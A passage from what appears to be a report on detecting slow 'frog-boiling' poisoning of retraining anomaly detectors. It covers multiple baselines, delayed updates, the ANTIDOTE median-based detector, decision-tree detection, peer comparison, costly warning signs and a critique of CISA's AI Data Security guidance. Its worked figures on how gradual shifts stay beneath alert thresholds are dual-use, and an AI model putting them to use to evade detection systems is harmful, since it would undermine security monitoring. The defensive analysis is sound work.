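A service can also run several moving baselines at once, some updating quickly and others slowly. The invented detector never raises an alert for a steady rise if the rise is no steeper than the margin of 20 multiplied by the update fraction.

| Update fraction | Steepest rise that stays silent | Time to climb from 100 to 160 at that pace | Days of false positives after a harmless jump to 160 |
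|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 a day | 60 days | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 a day | 300 days | 110 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 a day | 600 days | 220 |

No baseline in the table closes the gap completely, but the slowest one lengthens a two-month climb to more than a year and a half. The long run of false positives in the last column is easier to manage if analysts review the slow baseline's alerts weekly and respond immediately only to those from the fast one.

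Comparing the three baselines also helps distinguish a sudden jump, which triggers alerts on all of them the same day, from a gradual rise, which triggers alerts only on the slow ones. Three weeks after a harmless jump, the fast baseline no longer triggers an alert and the pattern looks the same as a gradual rise, but the log can help show which it was.

A baseline from the same weeks of the previous year accounts for seasonal changes, which a baseline fixed in January handles badly by August. However, the earlier activity might itself have been a rehearsal, which was the problem the Shin Bet faced with the SIM cards. Comparing across years also requires long records, which are easy to keep for a depot's daily totals but for individual people mean storing years of movements, or at least summaries of them.

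### Holding new data back

Kloft and Laskov propose that a detector store new observations, rather than learn from them straight away, until there are enough to estimate the false-positive rate reliably. They suggest this might take 24 hours. If the rate is acceptable, the stored data enter the baseline. If it is too high, the operator loads an earlier, safe version of the detector and pauses updates.

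They set their web detector to reject 0.1% of harmless requests. To choose the false-positive limit for pausing, they simulated attacks with different shares of hostile traffic and recorded the highest false-positive rate each produced. They chose 0.5%, which is high enough that weak attacks would not repeatedly interrupt the administrator. Their theorem on capped false positives shows that a limit this tight gives an attacker little extra room to shift the baseline.

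The method needs a lot of data. The web server in the study received about 14,500 requests a day, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would give about 15 false positives a day and a rate of 0.5% about 73, which are easy to tell apart. The truck depot supplies one observation a day. Over a year, the same rates would give 0.4 and 1.8 false positives, which are too close to tell apart reliably. Fifty depots with a shared baseline would give 1.5 and 7.5 a month, which is workable if the service can be confident that most of them are harmless.

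The trigger fails for an own-history baseline because the slow rise produces no alerts, so the false-positive rate never goes up and the updates never pause.

The delay helps somewhat even without the trigger. If the invented detector waits two weeks before learning from each day's data, its baseline trails a rise of 1 a day by up to 34 units instead of 20. The detector then raises an alert on day 21, the same day as the fixed reference. The steepest rise that goes undetected drops from 1 a day to about 0.6. However, false positives after a harmless jump last 36 days instead of 22.

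Pausing also carries a risk, because ordinary drift raises the false-positive rate too. When the depot's new contract increased its traffic from 20 trucks a day to 30, the old baseline flagged about 31% of days. If an operator responded to those alerts by going back to an older baseline, the alerts would continue. Pausing is the right response to poisoning but not to a new customer, so somebody has to find out early in the pause which of them caused the alerts.

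### Medians in place of averages

When one day with 60 trucks entered the depot's window, it doubled the standard deviation and hid later surges for a month. Robust statistics limit this kind of damage. The median (the middle value) usually replaces the average, and the median absolute deviation (the middle value of the distances from the median) usually replaces the standard deviation. Statisticians multiply the median absolute deviation by about 1.48 to match the standard deviation for a bell curve. One extreme day in 30 hardly affects either figure, so the depot's upper limit would stay near 32 trucks.

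Rubinstein and colleagues built ANTIDOTE, their more robust detector for internet backbones, on this idea. Nelson, a member of the team, explains how it works in the thesis *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010). ANTIDOTE centres the data on a form of median. Like the ordinary detector, it then searches for the patterns with the largest spread, but it measures spread by the median absolute deviation, so a few wild swings on one route no longer count as a main pattern. It also uses medians to set the alert threshold.

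In tests with one week of poisoning, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the ordinary detector at any given level of junk traffic. It did slightly worse on clean data but better with as little as 5% extra traffic. The improvement held for most of the 144 routes, and on the few where the ordinary detector did better, both were nearly perfect.

Nelson also tested poisoning that grew week by week.

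| Weekly growth in traffic on the attacked links | Floods missed by the ordinary detector | Floods missed by ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | More than 50% after ten weeks | Under 20% after ten weeks |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls |
| 15% | More than 70% after three weeks | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls |

The faster schedules failed because ANTIDOTE rejected more and more of the junk as the amount grew. The slow schedules did less damage, but the damage kept increasing, though it seemed to be levelling off.

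These are the best measured results for any defence against slow poisoning of a detector that retrains, but the multi-week tests left out innocent drift, which is what makes the problem hard. Nelson generated the traffic for those tests so that it had no lasting trend. The real six-month records changed so much that the ordinary detector often performed badly from one week to the next even without poisoning. The team had also designed the poisoning methods with the ordinary detector in mind. The most sophisticated method was the least effective against ANTIDOTE, and Nelson leaves open whether an attack tailored to ANTIDOTE would do better.

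Robust statistics also work only if most of the data are sound. Even the best fail once half the data are manipulated, and a watched group supplies nearly all of its own history. If the depot's traffic rises steadily for a month, the median of the 30 days equals their average and trails the rise by the same 15.5 days. When the depot alternated between 28 trucks and 12, the upper limit based on the standard deviation was 44. Using the median absolute deviation would raise it to about 56, because every day in the window lies 8 trucks from the median and the multiplier of 1.48 is meant for data that follow a bell curve.

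### Training a program to recognise frog-boiling

An operator who knows what slow poisoning looks like can train a second program to detect it. Becker, Seibert and colleagues (2011), in *Securing Application-Level Topology Estimation Networks*, tried this on network coordinate systems, where researchers had first demonstrated frog-boiling. They used decision trees, programs that learn to sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The trees used seven measurements: the median error in the network's predicted delays, four comparisons of that error with its value one to four steps earlier, and two measures of whether the change was speeding up or slowing down.

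In simulations with 1,740 computers, the trees detected 98% to 99% of frog-boiling, with false positives of 1% to 3%. When the attackers moved 10, 100 or 1,000 times more slowly, detection stayed near 98% and false positives near 2%. On 500 real computers, the trees detected 96% to 98%, with false positives of 3% to 5%.

The design of the test may explain why the result for the slowest attacks looks too good. Becker and colleagues trained the trees on a random nine-tenths of the moments in a run and tested them on the rest, so each test moment had close neighbours in the training data. In the single-attack tests, the attack always filled the last 70% of the run. A coordinate network's error also tends to fall as the computers settle into position. A tree might therefore have learned to tell early moments from late ones, which would let it detect the attack however slow it was.

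The trees also needed plenty of attack-free data. In runs with mixed attacks, only 5% to 7.5% of the time was attack-free, and false positives rose to 33% to 48% in simulation and 52% to 95% on the real computers.

A service would find the coordinate network's defence hard to copy. It would need labelled examples of slow shifts, which it would probably have to insert into a simulated population like those of HAYSTAC. It would also lack the network's built-in check. Each computer in the network could measure the actual delay, so poisoning showed up as a growing error, but a depot that really sends out more trucks creates no such error.

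### Comparison with similar groups

Similar units provide the next best reference after a measured truth. An operator can track the difference between a depot and the average of its 49 neighbours, rather than comparing the depot with its own past, and run the cumulative sum on that difference. Holidays, bad weather and fuel shortages affect all the depots, so their effects largely cancel out and the allowance can often be smaller.

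| What happens | Fixed reference at each unit | Difference from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| One unit rises by 1 a day | Alarm on day 14 | Alarm on day 14 |
| The whole region grows by 1 a day | Alarm at all 50 units on day 14 | No alarm |
| An army raises activity at all 50 of its bases by 1 a day | Alarm at all 50 bases on day 14 | No alarm |

The second row shows that this method removes one large class of false alarms. However, an army that raises activity everywhere produces the same figures as a regional boom, so the method flags neither, as the third row shows.

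Choosing neighbours under separate control would help, but the most similar units often answer to the same commander. An air base, for example, has few good counterparts outside its own air force. Operators can recover some of the lost protection by comparing the group's total with a fixed reference. A regional boom then raises one alarm instead of 50, and analysts only have to explain why the whole group has shifted.

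### Which alarms to look into

Every method so far has to deal with harmless change, usually by adjusting the settings or adding a filter. Doubling the cumulative sum's alarm level to 80 delays the alarm for a rise of 1 a day until day 18. The delay is the same for the growing haulage firm and the unit preparing an operation, because their numbers are identical.

Suppose a service's tests flag 1,000 units in a year, 10 of which are preparing an operation. Investigating all 1,000 at one working day each would occupy more than four analysts full time. The service considers two filters. The first drops every unit that is growing in step with its region, which removes 80% of the innocent units and 80% of those preparing an operation. For the second, the service asks each unit for an order book or similar records, which clear 90% of the innocent units and, because some cover stories are good,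 20% of those preparing an operation.

| Filter | Innocent units left | Units preparing an operation left | Share of remaining cases that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| Drop units growing with their region | 198 | 2 | 1% |
| Drop units whose records explain the growth | 99 | 8 | 7.5% |

The regional filter saves 800 days of work but discards eight of the ten real cases. Picking 200 files at random would have done just as well. A filter is useful only if it removes a larger share of innocent cases than of real ones. Comparison with neighbours can do that when a unit preparing an operation tends to grow faster than its region. When innocent and hostile activity follow the same course, a stricter setting saves analysts' time only by missing more real cases, and telling the two apart requires information from another source.

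### Signs that are costly to rehearse

One way to detect a gradual shift is to look for preparations that a force would have little reason to make for an exercise. In late January 2022, American officials told Reuters that the Russian forces massing near Ukraine had brought in blood supplies for treating the wounded. Blood keeps for only a few weeks, so an army that stockpiles it for an exercise will probably have to throw much of it away. Ukraine's deputy defence minister denied the report. Russia invaded on 24 February.

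A warning sign is more useful if it appears much more often before real attacks than in exercises. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a build-up will end in an attack. A troop surge that occurs before 95% of attacks and in 90% of exercises raises that estimate only to about 10.5%. Blood supplies that appear before 80% of attacks and in 2% of exercises raise it to about 82%. These percentages are invented, but Culver's list of Chinese preparations, which includes field hospitals and blood drives, is based on the same reasoning.

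An opponent can make blood supplies a less informative sign by including them in more exercises. If they turned up in 40% of exercises, seeing them would raise the estimate only to 18%. But this would waste blood that hospitals need, so the sign stays useful for longer than one based on troop numbers.

Costly signs may also appear late, and a raid or a blockade may not need them. Their absence can falsely reassure people, as it did when the Hamas commandos' phones stayed in range on the night of 6 October 2023. A list of warning signs is safer if analysts treat one strong sign as enough to raise concern and don't dismiss that concern because any one sign is missing.

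Independent sources serve the same purpose as costly signs, but two agencies that rely on the same satellite company, or that have read each other's assessments, provide little more information than one. In 1973, for example, American officials were confident partly because Israel was. A second source is useful only if it also covers something that would differ if the activity were hostile, such as customers' payments rather than more photographs of the same trucks.

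### Closed alerts and accepted changes

A service can also poison its own records through the labels it gives to old alerts. In the army convoy example, a "harmless" label meant only that no attack had followed within two weeks.

A more careful log would distinguish alerts whose cause an analyst established, alerts after which nothing happened, and alerts nobody read. After 15 uneventful convoys, the formula gave a 4% chance that the next would be serious. If analysts had established the cause of only three and the formula counted only those, it would give 7.7%. That estimate is probably too cautious, since uneventful convoys are some evidence, but counting this way prevents unread alerts from being treated as reassurance.

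Random checks of closed alerts are of limited use because they can miss many serious ones. If reviewers reopened 300 and found nothing serious, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of all closed alerts were serious. For a service with ten thousand alerts a day, that could still mean up to a hundred serious ones daily. Sorting closed alerts by unit makes better use of the reviewers' time because it can reveal, for example, that one depot has had the same type of alert closed 15 times while its convoys grew from 40 trucks to 70.

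Even careful label review will not catch everything. In the malware study by Yang and colleagues, the attackers poisoned the classifier with harmless, correctly labeled programs.

A stronger rule would require someone to explain a large accumulated change before the detector treats it as normal. Suppose the invented detector's baseline may move up to 20 units from the last approved reference, then must stop until an analyst records a reason for the change. If activity rises by 1 a day, the baseline reaches 120 on day 38 and stops. Activity passes the resulting limit of 140 on day 41 and raises an ordinary alert, instead of climbing to 160 without one.

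The approval rule is much slower than the cumulative sum but requires less work. The baseline smooths out daily variation, so a noisy unit with no trend rarely needs a decision, and a unit growing by 1 a day needs one about every 20 days. The two methods can run together, with the cumulative sum as an early warning and the approval rule as a fallback.

The rule would fail if analysts accepted vague explanations, such as "seasonal increase" entered every three weeks. An approval is more useful if it includes the evidence, the size of the change it covers and an expiry date. Deliveries for a new customer might justify 30 trucks a day until the contract ends in June, but not a convoy of 140. Even when an explanation is true, the change may also have other causes.

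### What the official guidance recommends

The most prominent official advice on protecting training data is *AI Data Security*, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The NSA (2025) announced it on 22 May 2025, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) put the full text online the next day. Its intended readers include defence companies and the owners of national security systems.

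The guidance says that operators must distinguish data drift from poisoning. Its rule of thumb is that slow, gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack, because intruders often want a quick and significant effect.

This is reasonable as a statement about probabilities, because innocent drift is common and slow poisoning is probably rare. But it has a serious gap as a rule for sorting cases, because the guidance's remedies for drift include regularly retraining the model on the latest data. An operator who mistook a gradual baseline shift for drift and retrained the model would complete the shift for the group. The guidance does not discuss poisoning that builds up over many rounds of retraining, although researchers had demonstrated it more than 15 years earlier.

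Much of the other advice addresses a different danger, altered or fabricated data. Digital signatures, cryptographic checks and an unalterable log of changes would show whether anyone had tampered with the depot's truck counts. They would not detect a gradual shift, because the trucks really did leave. The recommendation to remove suspicious data points before each training run has a similar limit, because every step of the shift passes as normal.

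Some of the measures do carry over. The guidance recommends fresh validation whenever new data enter a model and cross-checking data against other sources. It suggests trusting material collected from the web only if it appears on many separate sites, which is a form of peer comparison and likewise depends on the sites being independent. It also recommends delays and reviews before the release of public datasets such as copies of Wikipedia, so that an attacker has to keep control of the data for longer. This works well against a vandal whose edit survives for an hour, but a group that has been changing its routine for six months has already controlled the data for long enough.

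The guidance also advises operators to compare the distribution of the training data with that of newer data. If they retrain every month and compare new data only with the latest training set, each comparison covers about a month of change, and a slow shift looks small every time. Keeping the first training set and comparing new data with it as well would take almost no extra effort.
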